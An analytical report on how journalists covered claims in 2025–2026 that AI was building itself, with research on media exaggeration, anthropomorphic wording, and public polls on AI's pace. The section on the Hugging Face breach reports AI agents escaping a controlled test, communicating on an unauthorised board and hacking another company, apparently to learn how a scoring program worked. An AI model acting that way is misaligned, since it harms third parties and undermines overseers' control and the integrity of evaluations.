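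Many people reached the same conclusion without a journalist's help. Landymore describes users of a Reddit forum on the singularity who were already joking about losing their jobs to machines, and a newsletter writer who posted "so it begins!" on X.

### Anthropic's report in June

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, was harder for journalists to report accurately, because its title describes AI building itself as if it were already happening, while its second paragraph says it has not happened. However, the sentence "We are not there yet" appears near the top, and most of the coverage included this point. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that AI had not crossed that threshold. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted the sentence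 in full. The Insider's Russian-language article *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ* also reported that Anthropic believed such AI did not yet exist and was not inevitable.

Headlines lost more of the meaning. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* presented a possibility described in the article as something already under way. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* is ambiguous. Anthropic's figure refers to code merged into the company's codebase, so the headline is correct if "its own" means Anthropic's. Many readers will take it to mean Claude's, and think the model is rewriting 80% of itself. But a language model's abilities lie mainly in billions of numbers that training adjusts automatically and nobody writes as code.

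Coverage distorted the proposal for a pause more than anything else. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development of the most advanced AI. It expected to slow down or pause itself if other leading developers verifiably did so too. But it said nobody can yet verify this, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer who secretly carried on could take the lead. It thought a pause by a single company would mainly change who was in front.

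According to Fortune's headline, Anthropic "urges a global pause on development". Nolan repeats this in her opening paragraph and gives the conditions only later. The Insider's headline likewise turned the option of slowing down into a call to do so. Other headlines of similar length got it right, so lack of space doesn't explain the change. Reuters' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) included "if risks rise", and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* added that the company wanted the world to have "an AI pause button". The metaphor conveys the idea of an option well, since people can choose whether to press a button.

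The difference affects how readers judge the company. Only days earlier, Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and Nolan reports that some observers suspected it of stirring up hype. Demanding a pause while preparing to go public looks hypocritical. Offering to stop if rivals verifiably stopped is at least consistent, although the promise requires little of the company as long as no arrangement for a verified pause exists.

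Scientific American went beyond Anthropic's own caveats by including views from outside the company. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, thought the increase in AI-written code showed that the technology was helpful but was not "a great leap". He also doubted that the call to slow down was genuine. The magazine quoted a Bluesky post in which Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were joining a "hype train". Neither had access to Anthropic's internal data, so their scepticism was not based on measurement. But readers could learn from their comments that the significance of the figures was in dispute, which they could not have learned from a summary of the company's report.

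According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" suddenly spread on social media after Anthropic published a report largely about gains in software engineering. The report became known there for recursive self-improvement, even though it said this had not happened.

### The singularity in August

On 6 August the news site Axios reported that leading figures in the industry believed the singularity had begun. The article, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, defines the singularity as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution". By that definition, the singularity had begun by February at the latest, when OpenAI said that Codex had accelerated its own development. The article's next sentence raises the possibility of an "intelligence explosion" that changes civilisation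 faster than people can understand or control. This is a much stronger claim, but the article doesn't distinguish it from the first.

Axios divides its articles into short labelled blocks. The statement that people "still select research goals, validate results" and oversee the computing infrastructure appears in the fifth, "The big picture". It comes after the opening, an explanation of why the news matters, an account of departures and role changes at Google, and a series of remarks by company leaders, such as Sam Altman's comment on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity". But the next line says that pieces of the loop are beginning to fall into place. A later block, "Reality check", warns that daily life may change slowly even if there is an intelligence explosion, which casts doubt on the consequences of the claim but not on the claim itself.

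None of this makes the article false. Axios attributes the claim to "AI's architects" in the headline and makes the second sentence conditional on their being right. But everyone quoted works for an AI company, and the article treats the upheaval at Google as institutional evidence that something extraordinary is approaching. Leaving a large company to found a start-up for automating research shows that people believe in the idea, but it also gives them a financial interest in it.

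The order of a story matters because many people see only the top. *Sharing without Clicking on News in Social Media* (Sundar et al., 2024) analysed more than 35 million Facebook posts and found that people had shared about three-quarters of the links without opening them first. Some of them may have read the story at another time, but anyone who saw only the headline will miss a correction further down.

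### Where exaggeration starts

In February OpenAI claimed that the model had helped to create itself. Some headlines exaggerated the claim, but several journalists toned it down. Researchers have found that exaggeration often starts at the source in health news too. In *The Association between Exaggeration in Health Related Science News and Academic Press Releases* (2014), Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011 with the scientific papers they announced and the 668 resulting news stories.

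The researchers checked press releases for three kinds of exaggeration: advice that went beyond the paper's, claims of cause and effect based on correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from experiments on animals. Each kind appeared in 33% to 40% of the releases. When a release overstated cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. When a release exaggerated what animal experiments showed about people, 86% of the stories did too, compared with 10% when it did not.

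These are also correlations, and press officers and journalists may independently exaggerate the same findings. In *Claims of Causality in Health News* (2019), Adams and colleagues tested whether press releases influence the news. Working with nine British press offices, they randomly selected releases to adjust so that the wording matched the strength of the evidence. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases for the adjusted releases, compared with 52% for the others. The difference was much larger when the researchers grouped releases by the wording the press offices actually used, but that comparison was no longer random. So press releases probably do influence the news, but the trial could not establish by how much.

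Caveats also seem to pass from press releases into news stories. Sumner and colleagues' follow-up study, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), combined nearly a thousand releases from universities and journals. News stories were far more likely to contain a caveat if the press release had one, and journalists were no less likely to cover releases with caveats.

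The two AI cases fit this well. Anthropic put "We are not there yet" in its announcement, and outlets in several countries repeated it. OpenAI put its threshold result in a separate document, and the coverage left it out. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a laboratory that wants readers to know about a limitation should simply state it beside the claim.

The percentages from health news do not apply to AI company announcements. Sumner and colleagues could measure exaggeration because each press release had a peer-reviewed paper behind it. OpenAI's announcement had no such paper, and the closest equivalent was the company's own system card. A reporter could not have asked an independent scientist to check the claim against the training logs. Universities also want attention, but they are not usually selling what they describe. Company posts also reach the public directly, as the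 Reddit reactions show, so careful reporting would not be enough to stop an exaggerated claim from spreading.

### Making the model the subject

OpenAI's two sentences about Codex describe the same events, but one calls the model "instrumental in creating itself" and the other describes a team using it. Headline writers nearly always choose the first because it is shorter and stranger.

*AnthroScore* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measures such wording. It hides the word for the technology in a sentence and uses a language model to predict what could fill the gap. If "he" or "she" is more likely than "it", the sentence treats the technology like a person, and its score is positive. "It" fits best in "the team used ___ to find the error", while a person fits better in "___ managed the deployment and was proud of the result". Because the method doesn't rely on a list of words, it can detect anthropomorphic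 language in a sentence without obvious terms such as "thinks" or "wants".

Researchers scored 15 years of scientific papers, and news articles that cited them, for anthropomorphic language. It had increased steadily in the papers, and papers about language models had the most. News headlines scored higher than the papers they cited, so journalists add to a tendency that was already growing in the research. Some of the gap may come from style, since headlines favour short sentences with an active subject. The score also doesn't measure accuracy. For example, "Codex found the bug" treats the program as an agent but may be accurate.

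Experiments on how readers respond have had mixed results. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein and colleagues had people read about an artwork made with AI, with the system described as either a tool or an agent. Those who read the agent description saw the system as more human. They also assigned less responsibility to the artist who used it and more to the technologist who developed it. If the same holds for coding models, saying that a model "built itself" shifts credit from the engineers who used the model to the company that made it. At OpenAI these are largely the same people, so the company has little reason to object to the wording.

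Trust seems harder to change. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI systems, written with or without human-like language. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the systems described in human-like language, and the type of product appeared to matter more. Neither experiment tested headlines about AI building itself. There is decent evidence that such wording changes whom readers credit, but weak evidence that it changes how capable or reliable they think the system is.

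### Whether the headlines were roughly right

A defender of the headlines could argue that "helped build itself" prepared readers in February for what followed better than the caveat "Not quite" did. Landymore reassured his readers that month that the model had only helped human coders with some tasks. He also found the basis unclear for a claim by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, that AI now generated "pretty much" all of Anthropic's code. By June Anthropic had measured the share at more than 80%, and by September both Anthropic and OpenAI reported that AI was doing substantial parts of their research under human supervision.

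This defence works for the headlines that used "helped", because they were true when they appeared and pointed readers to a real change that was still speeding up. It also exposes a weakness in much sceptical coverage. Any caveat about how much AI contributes describes a particular month, so a journalist who offers it as a general reassurance will soon mislead people.

Caveats about who is in charge have held up much better. Axios' statement that people choose the goals and validate the results was accurate in August, and OpenAI said much the same about its own research in September. The claims that AI "trained itself" and was "rapidly building its own AI successor" were wrong when they appeared and still wrong in October. If an AI system does one day design and train its successor alone, those claims will still be inaccurate accounts of 2026, and readers will have seen the event reported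 several times before it happened.

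## What non-specialists believe about AI and its pace

People who read that a model "helped build itself" interpret the claim using whatever idea of AI they already have. Researchers call such an idea a folk theory, an informal explanation people use to predict how a technology behaves. A folk theory can be useful even if it is wrong about the mechanism. For example, someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine will get good answers to many questions, and will be misled mainly when the chatbot invents a source. Most surveys of these beliefs are American.

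### How people think a chatbot works

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 adults how AI chatbots work. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses the published data. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. But when asked what the AI does when it responds to a question, only 28% chose the answer that Mishra counts as correct, "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". Another 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person writes each answer.

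The database answer is partly right, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply. But the model still composes the text, which may not match what the search found.

Another mistake, the belief that programmers write down rules for AI, matters more for the idea that AI is building itself. When asked how AI learns to write, 33% of poll respondents gave this explanation, while 39% said that it read huge amounts of text. People who believe programmers write the rules are especially likely to misread the headline about Claude writing 80% of its own code and think that the program now writes the rules that govern it. This is an inference from the poll answers, but it suggests that some people would misunderstand even an accurate headline.

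Mishra worries that people who picture a chatbot as a database will trust it too much. That may be true of some individuals, but there is little sign of it in the population as a whole. People evidently learn that chatbots make mistakes without learning why. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults in March, only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports similar caution from a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults. Nearly three-quarters agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 53% said AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real.

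*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) reports how nearly 13,000 Americans completed the phrase "AI is like" in their own words, without the fixed options of a multiple-choice question. The researchers collected the answers between May 2023 and August 2024, grouped them by meaning with software, and merged similar groups by hand into 20 common metaphors. The most frequent were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). No single metaphor dominates, so a writer who calls a model a "tool" or a "mind" will match how only a small part of the audience already pictures AI.

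The share of Americans' metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34% over the period, as more people compared it to a teacher, friend or assistant and fewer to a computer. But the score for how competent the metaphors made AI seem fell by 8%. The data end before Anthropic released Claude Code, so they don't measure how people see agents that work alone for hours.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of the 5,154 adults surveyed in July 2026 say they understand the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Their average score was 48%, about what they would have got by guessing if they had to choose one answer or the other.

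Daily users were much more confident but hardly better informed. Although 82% of them said they understood the basics, they scored 49%. Similarly, in the Searchlight poll, 27% of regular users knew how a chatbot produces its answers, about the same as everyone else. This may be because people learn what AI is good for by using it, which doesn't require knowing how it works.

The Rutgers figures probably overstate how many people use AI heavily. The researchers recruited online without random selection, and 27% of their respondents used AI every day. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is based on a randomly recruited panel surveyed the same summer, only 16% had used it almost every day in the past month. The Rutgers sampling method is less likely to distort the comparison between daily users and others than the totals.

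### Whether people believe that AI is building itself

No published poll appears to have asked people directly whether AI is building itself. One can only infer what they believe from their answers to other questions, and those answers support different conclusions.

In the Wisconsin survey, Eom and colleagues found that 41.5% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Only 22.3% agreed that such systems can make the right decisions without human supervision. Someone who gave the typical answers would probably doubt that AI could design its own successor. But before asking these questions, the survey described AI as technology that can "learn" and change, and said that some of it works without human supervision. Without that description, more people might have said that AI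 only follows instructions.

Whether they would have been right depends on what counts as telling an AI what to do. People chose the problem for Anthropic's AI agents, which was how to supervise a stronger model, but nobody told the agents which experiments to run.

About 65% of respondents in the survey agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that these systems can only do what people tell them. Since 41.5% held that belief, at least 7% must have agreed with both statements. Some of them may have meant that the companies should be responsible. Others may not have a settled view of what AI is, which could make them more easily influenced by the wording of a headline.

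More people expect AI to become independent. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 40% of American adults considered it likely that AI would think on its own within 20 years, not counting those who answered "somewhat likely". Among the AI experts surveyed, 48% considered it unlikely. Pew asked these questions in 2024. A system could think independently without being able to build a better AI, or build one without thinking independently.

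*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is more relevant to recursive self-improvement because it described "superhuman AI" as systems that, among other things, improve their own capabilities and design even better AI systems. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Two-thirds of respondents thought that somebody would develop superhuman AI. But few expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI at the level of human experts quickly leads to superhuman AI, although they had just read that many researchers believe this could take months or even weeks.

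People also rarely bring up the idea on their own. Only 2% of the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected compared AI to a form of life that can spread and grow, perhaps beyond human control. One person called AI a tree of knowledge that is "continuously growing". Another 4% compared it to a child, which learns from those around it and may eventually create things by itself. Each person gave only one metaphor, so many more may have held such a belief without mentioning it.

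Small changes in wording can produce very different totals. Android Central reported a poll in which 61% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for people to control. At least 24% must have given both answers. A person can consistently think two conflicting outcomes are possible, but a poll that asked only one of these questions would have made the public seem either sceptical or frightened, depending on which question it asked.

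Many Americans probably expect AI to improve itself one day, but few seem to have thought by late 2025 that it was already doing so. That could have changed, since all these surveys with known dates took place before February 2026, when OpenAI described a model as "instrumental in creating itself." Future pollsters would also have to specify which meaning of "building itself" they were asking about.

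The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked forecasters more precise questions about how AI would affect AI research and development, partly to test the idea that AI-driven improvements could lead to an explosion of capabilities. These questions were about the future, however, and answering them required following the subject closely.

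### How fast people expect AI to improve

The best comparison between the public and specialists comes from the same organisation, which asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the groups agreed about the next few months but disagreed sharply about the years after that. The questions on software tasks used METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than the better-known 50% version.

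| Median forecast | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task AI can complete by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year when AI can complete 8-hour tasks | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Year when general AI exists, if it arrives before 2100 | Not reported | 2050 | 2047 |

The public's two forecasts imply that progress will slow sharply. An increase from 3 hours to 8 is about 1.4 doublings, which the public expected to take more than ten years after the end of 2026, or roughly seven years per doubling. The experts' forecasts imply a doubling about every three years. When the survey began, the longest time horizon at this success rate was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which passed the public's forecast for the end of the year and was about 20 minutes short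 of the experts'.

One new model is not enough to establish a rate, and the medians come from separate questions, so they don't show what any one person believed. A person could also reasonably expect long tasks to be hard for reasons that don't affect short ones. Still, if the experts' forecasts are right, the public underestimates the pace of AI, and METR's result suggests that the experts may underestimate it too. The public panel is largely made up of people who were especially engaged in earlier forecasting research, reweighted to match the American population. Its answers may therefore be weak evidence of what people who never think about AI believe.

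The forecasts for general AI are later partly because the definition is so demanding. A commercial system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person. Most of the panel would also have to agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. The median date of 2050 is conditional on that, so the experts' overall probability for 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. They were also very uncertain about the date. If such a system does arrive before 2100, they gave a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065.

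Experts and superforecasters have recently raised their estimates of AI's future importance more than the public has. The institute asked all three groups in the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters raised their estimate by 0.39 levels, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07.

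This may be consistent with the Quinnipiac poll, in which 51% of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said slower. People can be surprised by past progress without changing their view of the future. Respondents compared progress with whatever they had expected, which may have been very little. Someone who expected nothing in 2022 and then noticed ChatGPT would say "faster", and could still believe that the period of fast progress is over.

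An early British poll also found surprise at AI's progress. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,000 adults, probably in 2023, and 38% said recent progress had been faster than they expected, while 8% said it had been slower. The British and American questions were not identical, so the difference between the results may not reflect a change over time.

The public doesn't always give later dates for AI than specialists do. In another early poll, Public First found that people expected human-level AI between 2023 and 2029 on average, earlier than the leading prediction markets did, and that 28% thought it already existed. Many of that 28% probably had in mind a fluent chatbot rather than a system that could replace most professionals. Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*, also from the first wave of interest in ChatGPT,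 found that seven in ten adults believed AI tools could achieve general intelligence. People seem more willing to accept a dramatic but vague milestone than a modest and specific one, such as completing a day of programming.

### Where these beliefs come from

Personal use is the easiest influence to measure. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the United States over the next ten years to be negative, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Heavy users were as likely to expect a positive effect as a negative one.

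Using AI may make people more hopeful about it, but people who dislike AI also avoid it, and comparing different people can't separate the two effects. The gap also disappears on some subjects, such as privacy, which 68% or 69% of each group expected AI to harm. It was wide on medical research, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center had asked about in the spring, with 72% of heavy users expecting a positive effect compared with 31% of non-users. This question comes closest in the survey to measuring a belief about capability. The results fit the idea that people who see AI do useful work expect more from it but still don't trust the companies that run it to handle their data.

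Most people don't see much of that work. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. A year earlier, Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, found that 52% of adults used language models, and about half of those users did so less often than several times a week. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys from several countries, describes familiarity with AI as growing but uneven.

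The version people use also matters. Someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023 after catching one inventing a fact is judging a technology that has since changed a great deal. Free versions can also make AI seem less capable than it is if they offer older models or allow less work per request. Even someone who uses the newest chatbot for recipes and emails won't see anything like Anthropic's agents working on a research problem. This could plausibly explain the public's late forecasts, but the surveys provide little evidence for it. Annenberg, for example, asked how often people used AI, but not which version they used or whether they paid for it.

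Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make people less surprised by its pace. In the Quinnipiac poll, 64% of the youngest adults said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 29% of baby boomers, yet 54% of each group said it was advancing faster than they had expected.

People who have no other picture of AI can take one from fiction. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, some of those who compared AI to a robot mentioned the Terminator, and robot metaphors became more common between 2023 and 2024, even though the chatbots people were using have no bodies. Others described a genie or an all-knowing god. But the researchers asked for metaphors, which encourages people to borrow from stories, so the results are better evidence of which images come to mind than of what people predict.

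Work exposes people to AI whether or not they are interested. By the summer of 2026, 44% of employed Americans in the Rutgers survey used AI for work, and 31% said their job required it. AI can already do some white-collar tasks, but white-collar workers in the Quinnipiac poll were about as likely as blue-collar workers to think AI would reduce the number of jobs (71% and 73%). Only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Workers' views of the wider economy therefore probably come from something other than what they see at work, such as the news.

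### Whether people who know more are more worried

People who knew more about AI were more worried about it in Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute, which suggests that fear of AI doesn't come mainly from ignorance. Respondents saw a list of capabilities and said whether AI already had each one, would gain it later or never would. High scorers, who got at least 12 of 16 answers right, made up 24% of respondents, and low scorers, who got seven or fewer right, made up 15%. Among high scorers, 69% considered "systems improving without human permission" a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. For superhuman AI, 79% of high scorers and 48% of low scorers considered the risk of human extinction a good reason not to develop it.

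The survey's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, has an interest in this result. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), presents the survey as evidence of demand for the kind of rules that the institute advocates. The quiz may also have favoured worried people, because it counted deceiving people and acting to avoid being shut down among the things that AI can already do. People who follow warnings about AI are likely to know these facts, so the score partly measures exposure to those warnings.

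Low scorers may also have been less willing to call anything a good reason, since they accepted benefits less often too. For example, 68% of them thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers. But this can't explain the whole difference. For superhuman AI, high scorers were on average about 25 percentage points more likely than low scorers to accept the risks as reasons against development, and only about 8 points more likely to accept the benefits as reasons for it. Age and education could account for some of the rest, since high scorers were older and more often had degrees.

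Self-reported knowledge is less consistently related to concern. In the Quinnipiac poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. They were also more likely to be very excited (12% against 3%). In the Bryson Gillette survey, by contrast, people who described their knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually likely to support development without restrictions. Support was 46% in this group and 39% among people with low quiz scores. Many of the self-described experts may really have been experts, since people who worked on AI were the most supportive group, at 52%. But the people who worked on AI also had careers that depended on it, and the Rutgers results suggest that other confident respondents knew less than they thought.

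## Press coverage and public opinion, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 and March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The share who expected more harm rose from 44% to 55%. Between the two polls, journalists argued about whether AI would soon match people at everything, and then some reported that its progress was stalling. The most frightening news came after the second poll, in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into another company's computers and industry leaders called for a slowdown. Those headlines are therefore unlikely to explain the rise in concern.

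### What the news contains

Researchers have measured AI coverage for about a decade. In 2017 Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz reported that New York Times coverage of AI had grown sharply since 2009. Over the thirty years they studied, it had consistently been more optimistic than pessimistic, although fears of losing control of AI had become more common. A year later, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute in Oxford found that nearly 60% of British news articles on AI were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

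The optimism seems to have lasted on at least one subject, the use of language models in health. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how people wrote and spoke about this subject between December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and December 2024. Their keyword search of news articles, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit found 62,783 items, and they kept 21,773 after filtering with the help of a language model.

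The tone was generally positive and became more so over time. Most items described a single case, such as one patient's experience with a chatbot, and left out the wider consequences for medicine or the law. The risks they mentioned mostly concerned wrong information. Few explained that a language model composes its answers, which may be part of the reason so many people think a chatbot looks them up in a database. News articles and press releases discussed wider consequences more often than TikTok and Reddit posts, which said little about risk.

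The study is weak evidence of how journalists covered the laboratories in 2026, because it ends before 2025 and health is a favourable subject for AI. Coverage of risks may also differ elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues cite research on worldwide news in which societal, legal and rights-related risks dominated. Someone who read a lot of that coverage could become worried about AI without ever thinking about AI that improves itself.

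### The columnists' dispute in spring 2025

In March 2025 Ezra Klein of the New York Times published a conversation with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden administration on AI. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2025), an interview with the journalist Max Read, Klein reported that people from AI labs and government kept telling him "It's really about to happen". They meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that can match or exceed people at any cognitive task, and they expected it within two to three years. Later that month Kevin Roose, the paper's technology columnist, wrote that what was happening in AI was "bigger than most people understand".

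Read disagreed that journalists were underestimating AI. He saw plenty of scepticism on social media and among novelists, but the best-known technology columnists at the biggest newspapers were not sceptics, and he thought the Times had done much to drive the latest wave of hype. His main complaint was that AGI has no agreed definition and cannot be measured, yet people imagine it arriving at a single moment.

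He also pointed out that journalists who write that AGI is near help AI companies raise money. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft allowed OpenAI to end the partnership if its board declared that it had achieved AGI. Read conceded to Klein and Roose that people in the industry talk this way, but he thought journalists should keep some distance from the industry's framework. He said one could drop the term "AGI" without claiming that AI doesn't work, and he preferred to compare language models to the printing press.

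Klein's evidence was that many well-placed people had told him the same thing. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they work for a few companies, have seen the same internal results and have a financial stake in the outcome. But they had seen systems that outsiders had not, and a journalist who discounted them completely would have missed real information. Read's argument gives a reason to be suspicious of such sources but no way to tell whether they are right.

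Roose's claim has held up well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey a year later, the public still expected much slower progress than the experts did, and the laboratories' own figures on AI-written code had risen steeply. Read's objection to the vocabulary has held up too. By August 2026 industry leaders were announcing the singularity, while the median expert still placed general AI, on a very demanding definition, decades away. It is too early to judge the forecast of Klein's sources, which runs to 2027 or 2028.

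### Reports of a slowdown

Five months after Klein's and Roose's articles, many reporters came to the opposite conclusion. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Sam Altman had compared talking to it to consulting an expert with a doctorate, but users quickly found silly mistakes and complained that OpenAI had removed an older model they liked. Within days the New Yorker published Cal Newport's *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Newport, a computer scientist, argued that making models larger no longer improved them as much as it had in earlier years, and that laboratories had turned to refining existing models.

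These reports were complacent, judging by later measurements. Between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, Anthropic's models became far better at speeding up a small training program, and in May 2026 one new model doubled the record on METR's stricter measure of time horizon. Neither test covers all of AI research, but both sets of results would look very different if progress had stalled in August 2025.

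Newport may still be right on the narrower point that making models larger brings smaller gains, even if other methods, such as training models to work as agents, bring bigger ones. But it was a mistake to conclude from the limits of one method that AI in general was slowing down. A product launch is also a poor basis for judging the pace of progress. GPT-5 disappointed people partly because OpenAI had led them to expect so much. When companies release models every few months, each one will look only slightly better than the last, even if the change over a year is large.

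### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 journalists had a story to report that needed little exaggeration. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI then found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. According to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the agents had escaped from a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face's systems, and at first neither company knew.

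On 26 August, METR published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had thought were isolated from each other had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

Fortune called this a "rogue AI attack" in a headline, and AFP wrote that nearly 700 agents had "coordinated" it. Both descriptions are defensible, since nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. "Rogue" can also suggest a rebellion against people, though, and METR's explanation is less dramatic. The loss of control was real, unlike the one reported in headlines in 2017, when Facebook's chatbots drifted away from English. But the agents were not building a better AI, so the breach is not direct evidence about recursive self-improvement.

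### What pollsters asked

By the autumn of 2026 there were many polls on AI, and some appeared contradictory. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five that used probability samples, for which researchers select people at random. It leaves out polls from opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be very inaccurate. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center asked the same question of a random sample and got 3%. Such errors matter less for answers that most people give than for rare ones, because a few careless or joking respondents can make a rare answer look several times more common than it is.

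In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive about AI, but the size of the gap depended on whether people could choose a middle answer. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) both offered one, and only 9% gave the positive answer in each. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and 34% were positive. Ipsos also offered none in its October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and 42% were positive. The share of negative answers varied much less, from 39% to 57%. The questions also differed in other ways, but many people who favour AI when they have to choose seem to favour it only mildly.

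Other pollsters asked about the pace of AI. YouGov (2026) did so for The Economist in May, using an opt-in panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In mid-September, several pollsters asked directly about slowing AI down. Besides the Reuters/Ipsos poll, Public First ran one in six countries for Politico, and the Ukrainian outlet Irtafax covered the poll in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). YouGov ran another for CBS News, which reported it in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

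| Fieldwork | Pollster and sponsor | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–7 April 2025 | Quinnipiac University | 1,562 US adults | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 44% harm, 38% good |
| 19–23 March 2026 | Quinnipiac University | 1,397 US adults | The same | 55% harm, 34% good |
| 4–11 May 2026 | Gallup, with Bentley University | 3,270 US adults | Does AI do more harm, more good or equal amounts? | 39% harm, 9% good, 52% equal |
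| 9–11 May 2026 | YouGov, for The Economist | US adults, opt-in | Is AI development too fast, about right or too slow? | 71% too fast, 27% about right, 2% too slow |
| 22–28 June 2026 | Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults | Are you more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% equally |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First, for Politico | Over 2,000 adults in each of six countries | Should developers pause, or continue with more powerful AI? | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
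| 16–18 September 2026 | YouGov, for CBS News | 2,051 US adults | Should AI development slow down or stop? | Most wanted to slow it but not stop it |
| 17–20 September 2026 | Ipsos, for Reuters | 1,277 US adults | What is AI's impact on society? Would slowing down be good or bad? | 39% negative, 11% positive; 55% good, 13% bad |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | US adults | The same as in April 2025 | 53% harm, 34% good |
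| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC | 2,140 US adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, about right or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
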